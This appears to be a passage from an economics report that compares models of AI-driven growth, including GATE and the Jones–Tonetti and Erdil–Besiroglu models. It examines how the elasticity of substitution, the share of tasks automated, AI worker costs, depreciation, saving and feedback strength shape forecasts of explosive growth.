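In another simulation, machines take over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Human labour is abundant at first, because many people have lost their old work and there are too few machines to make their help valuable. After about nine years, there are enough machines to make human labour scarce again. Wages recover, and their growth then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. An economy could therefore go through a decade of dramatic change and still return to slow growth.

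The main argument for a maximum is that human brains have finite computing power. Any task people can do therefore needs only a finite amount of computation, which machines should eventually have. This is a good reason to expect that machines will be able to do these tasks, but a weaker reason to expect that people will let them. Korinek and Suh themselves suggest that society may reserve some work for people, such as the work of judges and priests.

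Reserving even a small share of tasks for people could limit growth. If people kept tasks worth 1 percent of costs and didn't increase their output, unlimited machines for everything else would raise output about 7-fold at σ = 0.3 and 1,200-fold at σ = 0.61. But a shortage of priests is unlikely to hold back the production of cars or medicines. Using a single σ assumes that every task is equally hard to do without, which probably exaggerates how much the work people keep out of tradition would limit output.

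People might also invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do before language models existed. If machines can do each of those smaller tasks, they can do the new job. This argument is weaker for new jobs in which customers pay for a human to do the work.

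Farboodi and colleagues derive how far automation eventually goes by comparing σ with the speed at which additional data becomes less useful. If σ is low enough by this comparison, machines in their model approach full automation and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. This holds even when tasks are poor substitutes, because machines take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the shift of spending towards people's work. A low σ still slows growth while people have tasks left to do.

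### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) combines these mechanisms in a simulation that anyone can run online. The automated share of work in GATE depends on how much society invests in AI, whereas in most of the models discussed so far, the economist chooses that share.

The simulation has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and on hardware and software research into "effective compute", which is the amount of computation adjusted for better software. The second turns effective compute into automation. Over most of its range, each tenfold increase automates the same number of additional percentage points of tasks, until machines can do everything. Computing power left over from training runs AI workers, whose number on each task equals the available compute divided by what the task requires. The third part calculates output:

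Y = A × T^(1−α) × K^α

T combines all labour tasks, whether done by people or AI workers, using the formula with σ = 0.61. K is ordinary capital, and α is 0.35. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investments to make people as well off as possible over time. The higher output then pays for more AI.

GATE holds technology outside AI, A, constant, so it leaves out the feedback that makes growth explode in many other models, where AI researchers improve technology in general. Growth in GATE comes from adding AI workers and capital. After full automation, growth in models of this type tends to level off at a high rate instead of reaching a singularity.

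Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year at somewhere between 50 and 70 percent automation. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, were surprised by such large effects so far from full automation.

These results are compatible with the weak-links argument. With σ at 0.61 and 30 percent of tasks automated, unlimited AI workers could raise output at most about 2.5-fold, even after displaced workers had moved and ordinary capital had caught up. A 2.5-fold rise over five years is still 20 percent a year. Growth is high at 30 percent automation because the simulated economy gets there quickly. If automation then stopped, growth would fade as output approached its limit.

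Automating later percentage points of tasks also raises the ceiling more than automating early ones. Automating the first 10 percent of tasks raises it by a factor of 1.3, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it by a factor of 5.8, because the number of tasks left to people halves. Growth can therefore accelerate even if machines take over the same number of tasks each year.

Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions. Displaced workers couldn't change tasks. The planner treated spending on AI research as a tenth as effective as it was, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Investors believed there was a 50 percent chance that automation would stall at 30 percent of tasks. With all three frictions, growth was 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation and still became explosive around full automation. Making tasks much harder to substitute for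 one another also typically didn't stop growth from accelerating sharply in the first few years.

Frictions slow the approach to full automation in GATE's simulation, but the true path always leads there, so the result about frictions is less reassuring than it looks. GATE can show that growth may be very high before machines do every task, provided that they eventually will, but not what happens if some tasks are never automated.

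The short-term predictions of Epoch AI's model are also poor. Its default simulation has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. Part of the error comes from the model's planner, which invests far more in AI than companies and governments do. The model also leaves out the time businesses need to adopt new technology and the robots that physical tasks require. Both omissions raise predicted growth, while omitting any effect of AI on research outside AI lowers it. Epoch AI describes the simulations in its documentation as conditional on their assumptions and more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers. The pattern that holds despite these flaws is that growth can be high long before automation is complete, if the automated share of tasks rises quickly.

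In a review that Epoch AI released, the economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for publication but called the fixed σ a significant limitation. AI that does routine work may make experienced staff more valuable, and later, more capable AI may supervise or replace them, in which case σ would change during the period that GATE simulates. Golub thinks many of the qualitative predictions could be fragile if σ changed over time or varied greatly across the economy. He also asked how new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs developed by AI, would affect the results.

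### A small share, a small effect

By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Potlogea and Ho report that he forecast an increase in US output of less than 2 percent over ten years.

When machines take over only a few tasks and do them somewhat more cheaply, productivity rises by roughly the tasks' share of costs multiplied by the percentage saved. If AI saved a quarter of the cost of tasks that made up 4 percent of the economy, productivity would rise by 1 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year.

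σ hardly matters in a calculation like this. Even infinitely good machines for 5 percent of the economy would raise output by only 2 percent at σ = 0.3 and 8 percent at σ = 0.61. Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's therefore differ mainly because of f. An economist who expects AI to take over a few percent of tasks in ten years should expect small effects, whatever they believe about weak links.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises the usual reasons for expecting a small share. Companies can profitably automate only some of the tasks that AI could do, and most measurements of cost savings come from tasks fairly easy for AI. More complex tasks, which depend more on context, may bring smaller savings. But these estimates depend heavily on the data used. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times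 his estimate.

The larger problem is that the rule describes a fixed set of tasks. If AI keeps learning to do harder ones, a forecast based on what AI could do in 2024 quickly goes out of date. It is better evidence about the effect of 2024's AI than about the whole decade.

### What is known about σ

Most estimates concern the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier studies by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average of 0.3. More recently, Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5. For GATE, Epoch AI used a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a survey by Knoblach and colleagues.

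GATE's substitution parameter, ρ, equals (σ−1)/σ. Epoch AI converted both ends of the range into ρ and averaged them to get −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of 0.61. The exact average is closer to −0.69, or a σ of 0.59. That small difference lowers the ceiling in the 95 percent example from about 100-fold to about 80-fold.

A more important problem is that these estimates may not measure σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new ones. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, because it describes how tasks substitute for one another while the division of work stays the same. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ and set it to 0.3.

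GATE uses the same kind of estimate directly as σ and then adds automation separately, which may count the benefit of giving machines new tasks twice. Jones and Tonetti have the better argument, but it shows only that σ is lower than the measured elasticity, not how much lower. If the average elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, σ could be below 0.3.

Spending on computers is good evidence that σ has been below 1, though it can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.6. If tasks substituted easily for one another, firms would shift so much work towards cheap computing that its share of income would rise. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Computers also took over new tasks during those years, which by itself should have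 raised their share.

All this evidence comes from earlier machines, and σ may be different for AI. The historical data include few cases of machines that could do nearly every task in an occupation.

### How much work machines do in 2026

The "automated share" has several meanings, and figures based on different ones can't be compared directly. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 81 percent for American private business in 2023 is the share of tasks that machines of any kind actually do. GATE's measure is the share of the work people do today that AI is *able* to do. If people do the remaining 19 percent of Jones and Tonetti's tasks, automating 30 percent of that work would raise their figure only from 81 to 87 percent.

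That step would take about 21 years at the historical rate of automating 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year, but it takes only a few years in GATE's default simulation. Much of the disagreement between the two forecasts comes from this difference in speed.

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines do about half of the tasks in retail and more than 85 percent in the computer industry. In the software industry, machines took over an average of 3.2 percent of the remaining tasks each year between 1987 and 2017, and the rate rose substantially over that period. These figures also depend on ChatGPT's estimates, and they end before companies began to use AI agents widely.

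For AI research in 2026, Anthropic's staff survey and OpenAI's figures on AI coding are only indirect evidence about f, the automated share of tasks, because they describe productivity and use. If staff can move to the tasks that AI can't do, their productivity can rise at most by a factor of (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)). Solving for f gives a rough estimate of the smallest automated share that could explain a given gain, such as the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported.

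| Gain in productivity | Smallest f at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| 4-fold | 62% | 50% | 42% |

If the fourfold gain were accurate, AI would be doing at least 40 to 60 percent of what these employees used to do. The true gain is probably smaller, and a twofold gain would lower the minimum to between 24 and 38 percent. Either range would be far above the few percent in cautious forecasts for the whole economy, but AI research is unusual because much of it is writing code and the researchers build the tools themselves.

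### Measuring f and σ together

Jones and Tonetti's task lists could be used to test directly whether automation has sped up. If the historical rate had continued after 2023, machines would do about 82 percent of the tasks in 2026. If a new survey found 85 percent instead, machines would have taken over 7 to 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, more than four times the old rate. For such a small difference to be convincing, people would have to check a sample of ChatGPT's answers and estimate the margin of error. Jones and Tonetti decided that having research assistants do the whole exercise would be too large an undertaking, but checking a few hundred tasks would take much less work. The survey should also record what machines can do separately from what firms use them for, since GATE depends on the first and output on the second.

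To measure σ, economists would need to observe how AI's share of total costs changes when AI becomes cheaper but keeps doing the same tasks. If AI's share of a hospital's costs falls as AI gets cheaper, σ is below 1, and the size of the fall shows how far below. Over longer periods, the hospital will also give AI new tasks, so the study would have to track those and remove their effect.

Measuring f and productivity in the same workplace would help to determine both f and σ. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks done by a laboratory's staff, who then complete four times as many projects of the same difficulty. σ must be at least 0.5, because a lower value would not allow so large a gain. If they complete ten times as many, σ must be at least 0.7. If the gain stays below twofold even though AI is fast and cheap, either σ is very low or the staff haven't been able to move to the remaining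 work. An AI company could test this by giving some teams more people for the tasks that AI can't yet do, and comparing the rise in their output with that of other teams.

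## How much output is reinvested in AI capital

Machines that can do every task raise output only after somebody has built them. How fast an economy can build them depends on the fraction of output it spends on new capital (the reinvestment rate, s) and on how much output each dollar of capital produces. If the machines are expensive or wear out quickly, an economy could automate every task and still grow at about today's rate.

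### Growth from capital alone

Suppose machines do every task and technology stands still. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, stays constant, and output grows as fast as capital:

growth rate = s / (K/Y) − depreciation rate

If a fully automated economy reinvests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. This growth doesn't slow as capital accumulates, because automation has removed the shortage of workers, but it is only about as fast as the world economy grows now.

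To grow 30 percent a year with the same machines, the economy would have to reinvest 88 percent of its output, leaving 12 percent for consumption. If the reinvested share s stays at 20 percent, K/Y has to fall from 2.5 to 0.57. Trammell and Korinek interpret the inverse of this ratio as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. A machine needs two and a half years to produce its own value at a ratio of 2.5, but only seven months at 0.57. Reinvestment alone therefore leads to explosive growth only if AI labour costs little relative to what it produces.

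Consumption can grow quickly even if making consumer goods still takes human labor. In a variant that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines build more machines without human help, while consumer goods require both machines and people, with σ equal to 1. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is 0.4 and capital grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 12 percent a year. If σ is below 1 in consumer goods, the supply of human labor limits consumption however fast capital grows.

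### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu turned this reasoning into an argument for explosive growth that needs no technical progress at all. Output in their version is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where L counts both people and AI workers, and each AI worker costs c dollars to build. They choose A so that the formula reproduces US output in 2019. The economy grows fastest if 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers and 30 percent into other capital. Before depreciation, it then grows at

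growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu start their estimate of c from the human brain, which by Joseph Carlsmith's best guess performs about 10^15 calculations a second. When they wrote in 2023, Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, cost about $30,000 and could do about 1.6 times as many calculations a second if it was busy 40 percent of the time. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the chips for one AI worker would cost between $15,000 and $20,000. They use $15,000. At that price K/Y is 0.66, and an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output grows by 30 percent a year.

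That price is now three years old. They cite a trend in which the cost of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years, which would bring the price down to about $6,500 by late 2026. The starting point is also uncertain. *GATE* puts the same chip at only about 10^15 calculations a second and its price at $40,000, so one AI worker would need a whole chip. The same trend would bring that price down to about $17,000 in 2026.

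Other parts of the estimate could be wrong by more than that. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is ten times his best guess, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices if the higher estimate is right. Their figure also leaves out robots, though they mention industrial welding systems at about $100,000 each. If half of AI workers needed one, the average cost per worker would rise by $50,000, far more than the chips cost, and growth at s = 20 percent would be about 12 percent before depreciation. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, while a rush to buy chips could make chips more expensive.

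Other errors make the calculation overstate the cost of chips per human job. It assumes that each AI worker runs around the clock but produces only as much as one person, who works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Correcting this would cut the cost by a factor of about four. AI software may also eventually need less computation than the brain does.

Machines can be cheap enough to replace workers but still far too expensive for explosive growth. With the same formula and US wages in 2019, a firm would gain by replacing an employee with a machine that cost up to about $230,000, even if the machine lost 30 percent of its value each year. Trammell and Korinek add that if machines can do all work at *some* price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. An economy could therefore automate everything with expensive machines, get a substantial one-time increase in output,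 and then grow slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a further objection to their own argument. Doubling the human population roughly doubles output but makes nobody richer. If the AI workers' own consumption doesn't count as output, all the growth has to come from the same number of people consuming more, and without new technology they might run out of things worth buying. They answer that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new inventions, which leaves room for a long but limited period of fast growth.

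### Wear and building time

Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation leaves out depreciation, which matters a great deal because chips don't last long. *GATE* assumes that 30 percent of the chip stock fails each year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 processors ran for 2.8 years on average before failing. If AI workers make up 70 percent of all capital and lose 30 percent a year, and other capital loses 5 percent, the whole stock loses 22.5 percent a year. The table applies this rate to different prices.

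| Cost of one AI worker | K/Y | Growth at s = 20%, before depreciation | After depreciation | s needed for 30% growth after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 (2023 estimate, extended by the price trend) | 0.37 | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| $15,000 (2023 estimate) | 0.66 | 30% | 8% | 35% |
| $40,000 (one H100 per worker) | 1.3 | 15% | none | 69% |
| $150,000 (higher estimate for the brain) | 3.3 | 6% | none | impossible |

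At $15,000, depreciation cuts growth from 30 percent to 8 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem in a footnote, calculating that the saving rate, s, would have to double to 40 percent if *all* capital depreciated by 30 percent a year. East Asian countries have saved that much, but few others have. The fall in chip prices since 2023 may have brought the required rate back to about 20 percent, though only for work that needs no robots.

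The assumption that chips lose 30 percent a year is doubtful. The Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019, and the processors that replaced its failed ones in 2017 lasted longer. If chips lose 15 percent a year instead, the share of output that must be reinvested at $15,000 falls from 35 percent to 28 percent. Falling chip prices don't justify a higher rate, because an outdated chip still does the same work as before.

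Factories also take time to build. GATE's documentation cites a study of 635 chip plants started between 1990 and 2020. Depending on the region, they took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. During that time, the money has been spent but produces nothing. This delay is a serious handicap in a fast-growing economy, because the plants that open today were funded from the smaller budgets of earlier years.

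Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by letting actual investment catch up gradually with planned investment. In their equations, the reinvestment needed for a given growth rate rises by a factor of

1 + growth rate × average delay

With 30 percent growth and a two-year delay, the factor is 1.6. If an AI worker costs $6,500, s would have to be 31 percent instead of 19. At $15,000, it would have to be 56 percent. An economy that would have grown by 30 percent without delays or depreciation grows by 21 percent with a two-year delay.

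They conclude that one can safely ignore delays of a few years because other uncertainties are larger. That is fair for the question of whether growth would be much faster than today, but less convincing for the 30 percent threshold, which their central case only just reaches even without the delay. In GATE, chip production is even harder to expand. Costs rise steeply when the stock of chips grows faster than plants and suppliers normally can, so part of a sudden burst of spending only raises prices. AI might shorten construction times, but it would have to do so early in the boom to help much.

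### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Investment cannot increase the supply of land, and some critics expect fixed inputs like land to stop growth soon after full automation. How much these inputs limit growth depends on their share of costs and on whether machines can substitute for them.

Suppose land accounts for 10 percent of production costs and σ between land and everything else is 1. Subtracting land's share from labour's exponent lowers the exponent from 0.6 to 0.5. In the four-sector feedback condition, the weight on automating production then falls from 1 to 0.83, and the sum of all the weights falls from 7.53 to 7.37. The share of tasks that machines must take over rises only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent, because most of the feedback comes from better chips and software, which need no extra land. In the model with one research sector, which lacks this feedback, the required share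 rises from 65 to 73 percent.

A fixed input such as land limits growth from capital alone more severely. If technology doesn't improve, growth eventually stops, as it does today when the number of workers is fixed. If technology improves steadily, Trammell and Korinek show that output eventually grows at technology's growth rate divided by land's share of costs. Technology growth of 1.3 percent a year, about its present pace, would produce 26 percent output growth with a land share of 5 percent and 13 percent with a share of 10 percent. They report that all natural resources combined now receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising.

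If σ between land and other inputs is below 1, land would limit output, and landowners would eventually receive almost all income. At σ = 0.3 and a starting land share of 10 percent, unlimited machines would raise output only 2.7-fold. The 13 percent figure and the small shift to 14 percent therefore depend on the same assumption.

However, there is enough land and energy for explosive growth, but only if it starts quickly. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If land and energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would fill the land after 16 years and use up the sunlight after 26.

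They also make a rougher estimate from past growth. Growth sped up about thirtyfold between the agricultural era and the present before one new bottleneck, population, stopped the acceleration. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. A single past case can't support a precise figure. After looking at specific inputs, they put the chance that one of them blocks explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent.

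### Why s drops out of the feedback condition

Growth from capital alone depends directly on s, but the threshold for an explosion in the feedback models does not, because the feedback depends on percentage changes. If output rises by 1 percent and people reinvest a constant fraction of it, investment also rises by 1 percent, whatever the fraction.

The investment share s changes the speed of growth. If an economy with λ equal to 1 and no depreciation doubles both the fraction of output it invests and the fraction of its machines that do research, it passes through the same stages in half the time. A singularity 40 years away would then be 20 years away. A forecast for a particular decade therefore depends heavily on s, even in these models.

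Farboodi and colleagues prove that in their model of automation through data, output becomes infinite in finite time even if the reinvestment rate s varies, as long as it never falls below some fixed positive minimum. Output might not explode if the fraction people reinvested fell toward zero as they grew richer.

### What the models invest and what the world invests

In most growth models, the economist sets in advance the share of output that is reinvested, s. In *GATE*, a hypothetical planner chooses s, knowing that full automation is coming. According to Potlogea and Ho, this planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. When the model launched three months earlier, the figure was 20 percent, or nearly $20 trillion.

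The sum is so large because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce that much value every year. Bringing full automation forward by even a year or two could therefore justify spending tens of trillions of dollars. The planner moves money from ordinary factories and buildings into chips long before AI produces much.

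Potlogea and Ho tested whether two of their frictions would lower the share of world output invested in AI. Lowering the returns companies get from AI research barely changed the share. When investors also doubted that full automation was possible, it fell to about 15 percent.

The world actually invests a far smaller share of its output in AI computing than GATE's planner does. GATE's documentation puts this spending at roughly $200 billion in 2024. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, that pace implies that spending grows about 75 percent a year and reaches about $600 billion in 2026. This extrapolated figure is a little over half a percent of world output, though the true figure could be well above or below it. Even if the true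 figure is twice as high, the share GATE's planner invests is about twenty times larger.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires less investment in AI, but still a lot. If an economy reinvests 20 percent of its output and puts 70 percent of that into AI workers, AI investment is 14 percent of output, about 25 times the estimated share for 2026. Many countries already invest 20 percent of their output in total, so people wouldn't have to consume less, but most investment would have to shift from other things to AI. If AI spending kept growing by 75 percent a year, it would reach 14 percent of world output in about six years, though that growth rate becomes harder to sustain as spending rises.

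Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors don't already spend trillions because they may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow convention. They say they can't identify the main cause, and they take the gap between predicted and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little. But the gap is also evidence against the model. GATE leaves out robots, and Epoch AI's launch announcement gives the 20 percent figure as an example of the unrealistic predictions that result.

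Other models besides GATE also produce high investment rates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report rates of 41 and 25 percent in their 2026 paper on research feedback, and call them unrealistic. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate-economy model, DICE-AI, in which the optimal rate of AI investment first falls, because research yields less as ideas get harder to find, and later rises, because the benefits of automation arrive slowly. GATE's high initial investment therefore depends on its assumptions about automation, and under other assumptions a planner may reasonably wait to invest.

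### Would people save enough?

Investment has to come from saving, but someone who expects their income to grow tenfold in ten years has little reason to save today. Economists call this consumption smoothing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting rapid growth from AI would therefore reduce saving and push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

The standard theory puts this in one equation:

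growth of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) / η

The parameter η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and rises later. GATE's documentation cites macroeconomic estimates between about 1 and 1.5. With η at 1.5 and impatience at 1 percent a year, people need a 4 percent annual return on saving to choose consumption growth of 2 percent a year, and a 46 percent return to choose growth of 30 percent.

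Cheap AI workers would easily earn that return. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a dollar of capital returns about 130 percent a year after depreciation if an AI worker costs $15,000, and 53 percent if one costs $40,000. At $150,000, the return is under 8 percent, and people would choose consumption growth of only about 4 percent a year. Consumption smoothing therefore leaves the earlier finding mostly unchanged, because saving is attractive enough for explosive growth when AI labour is cheap, and growth is slow anyway when it is expensive.

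The theory gives a rough figure for s, the share of output reinvested. When returns are very high, capital grows at about s times the return, while consumption grows at the return divided by η. The two grow at the same rate only if s is close to 1/η, which is 67 percent when η is 1.5 and 25 percent when η is 4. A share of 67 percent is hard to believe for any real society, but even 25 percent is higher than the 20 percent in Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation.

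Trammell and Korinek use the same equation to answer the objection that people might stop saving. If technology keeps improving, returns keep rising, and saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating without limit, unless η rises without bound as people grow richer, so that eventually they hardly care about having more later. This is conceivable, since people who already have everything they want may see no point in investing. But it would matter here only if it happened before growth reached 30 percent, and people in rich countries today still respond to a good return.

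Their reply covers the period after machines can replace workers. It applies less well to the years before, when people already expect to be rich but returns are still ordinary, and somebody has to pay for the first chip plants. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that expectations alone could change what households save and invest years before the technology arrives. Companies that expect large profits from AI can still borrow, but they will have to pay higher interest if households save less.

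Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Suppose the first group saves 10 percent and the second 40 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, the economy saves 22 percent. If machines do all the work and all income goes to capital, it saves 40 percent, even though neither group's saving habits have changed. Other economists they cite study the opposite case, in which retired people own most of the capital and spend it quickly. Redistributing AI income through taxes could also lower s if the recipients spend most of what they get.

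### Evidence on costs and saving

The most useful single figure would be the cost of having AI do a year's worth of a particular job as well as a competent employee. That cost should include chips, electricity, any robots and the time people spend checking the work. An estimate based on the brain's computation can't replace this figure, because AI systems may need far more or far less computation for the same job. Companies that run AI agents at scale could calculate it from their own accounts, at least for office work. For physical work, the price and working life of a general-purpose robot matter more than chips do.

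Data-centre operators know how many of their chips fail each year, and their data could replace the figure from Titan. Chip makers know how long new plants take when the whole industry is expanding at once, and the historical average may be too optimistic for that case. If national statistics separated AI investment from other computing equipment, economists could track its share of output each year and see whether it adds to other investment or replaces it.

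Financial markets offer some evidence on saving. Chow and colleagues propose using real interest rates to judge whether investors expect transformative AI, because rapid growth would raise them. But they find that people who expect AI to cause human extinction would also save less, so a rise in rates could reflect either expectation. Low long-term rates would more clearly suggest that savers don't expect their incomes to multiply, and that companies can still finance AI investment cheaply.

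## How small changes in the assumptions move the annual growth rate

Growth can settle at 20 percent a year or more even when the feedback strength is below 1, and it can stay near today's rate for decades when the feedback strength is above 1.

### Fast growth below the threshold

Jones and Tonetti derive a long-run growth rate for the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Call the growth of income per person g, population growth n and the feedback strength Φ. Total output then grows by g + n a year, and research spending grows equally fast. The resulting ideas and machines raise income per person by Φ times that amount, so g = Φ × (g + n). Solving for g gives

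g = Φn / (1−Φ)

The rate depends heavily on how close Φ is to 1.

| Φ | n = 1% | n = 0.5% | n = 0.33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9% | 4.5% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9.5% | 6% |
| 0.97 | 32% | 16% | 11% |

Jones and Tonetti's slow version continues the past pattern of automation. With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth (n) of 1 percent, its growth rate eventually approaches 19 percent. Halving population growth halves that rate. The last column uses the US labour force growth rate that Korinek and colleagues assume. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero for any Φ below 1, because the feedback only amplifies growth from another source.

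Small changes elsewhere in the calibration have large effects too. The long-run capital share in the slow version is 36 percent. If it were 38 percent, Φ would be 1.01 and growth would explode. Jones and Tonetti calculate the 36 percent from a number that describes how quickly tasks get harder to automate. They give that number as 3.46, which would make the capital share 41 percent and Φ 1.14. The reported share fits the 3.93 listed next to it, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers.

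The 19 percent growth rate also depends on the assumption that a decline in productivity from sources other than better people and better machines gradually fades to zero. In the calibration, this decline starts at 0.6 percent a year. If it stayed at that rate permanently, the same equations would give long-run growth of about 0.25 percent a year. A permanent decline of 0.3 percent a year would give growth of about 10 percent.

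### How long the approach takes

A long-run rate of 19 percent says little about this century. In the research equation, the growth rate of ideas rises when research spending grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Combining that with the formula above, with λ equal to 1 and a settled capital share, gives

yearly rise in g, as a fraction of g = n + (1 − 1/Φ) × g

When Φ is below 1, the second term is negative, so the growth rate can rise each year by at most 1 percent (n) of its current value. Growth of 2 percent can reach at most 2.02 percent after one year and takes at least 70 years to double. With Φ at 0.95, growth takes about 210 years to rise from 2 percent to 9.5 percent, and about 500 years to reach 18 percent.

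The next table applies this rule to different values of φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new research, with the other parameters held fixed.

| φ | r | Φ | Growth after 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| −2.1 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 19% |
| −1.9 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 57% |
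| −1.8 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 3.4% | 5.8% | infinite after about 340 years |

The values of r in this table all lie within the uncertainty of the US estimates. They lead to anything from ordinary growth to a singularity, but after 50 years the growth rates differ by only about one percentage point, so the differences in the last column matter little to anyone alive today.

The rule leaves out the drag on productivity, so it somewhat overestimates growth in the slow version. It gives 3.2 percent in 2075, compared with 2.5 percent in the full simulation.

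A complete recalibration would also change the other parameters. If r is lower than Jones and Tonetti assume, fewer new ideas must have produced the machine improvements they measured, so each idea must have improved machines more. The two changes largely cancel out. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ in which r doesn't appear at all:

Φ ≈ [people's own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output

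With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks and output growing by 3 percent, the approximate calculation gives 0.98 at σ = 0.3, and the exact one gives 0.95. That small difference moves long-run growth from 19 to about 40 percent.

In this approximation, σ and the speed of automation matter most. A σ of 0.32 would be enough for an explosion. At σ = 0.1, Φ would be 0.80 and growth would level off at about 4 percent. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent. In January, when Jones and Tonetti still used a σ of 0.5, Φ was 1.40, and by their rough formula income would have become infinite after about 178 years.

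### Starting growth

Above the threshold, both terms of the rule are positive, and the growth rate rises faster the higher it already is. The starting rate therefore has a large effect on the predicted dates.

In Jones and Tonetti's fast version, where all machines improve as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2 percent. The rule then gives growth of 6.0 percent in 2030 and 9.8 percent in 2040, and a singularity after 38 years. This is close to their full simulation, which gives 6.1 percent, 9.6 percent and about 40 years. Their rough formula, 1/((Φ−1) × starting growth), gives a singularity after only 23 years.

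With the same Φ and a starting rate of 2 percent, which is closer to actual US growth, the singularity comes after 68 years. Growth passes 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth, after 62 years, compared with 32 years when it starts at 4.2 percent. Population growth matters less here than in the slow version. With a constant population and a 4.2 percent start, the singularity comes after 46 years instead of 38.

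The sensitivity to starting growth also explains most of the rise in the fast version's 2040 growth, from 9.6 percent in March to 13 percent in May. In the May slides, Jones starts the simulation at 4.7 percent instead of 4.2, and under the rule, this change alone raises 2040 growth to 12.4 percent. Half a percentage point at the start therefore adds almost three points twenty years later, with no change in how strongly machines and research reinforce each other. The 13 percent figure also appears in the version of the paper discussed in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*.

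### A sudden jump in automation

Davidson and colleagues simulate a much faster-growing economy. Machines suddenly take over a fixed share of tasks, and software, chips, general technology and capital then reinforce one another. At the start, AI software improves by 110 percent a year and chips by 37 percent. The feedback strengths below are the weighted sums from the four-sector condition, in which σ is 1.

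| Share of tasks that machines take over | Feedback strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | no singularity, but output ends up doubling every year |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | singularity after about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | singularity after about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | singularity after about 6 years |

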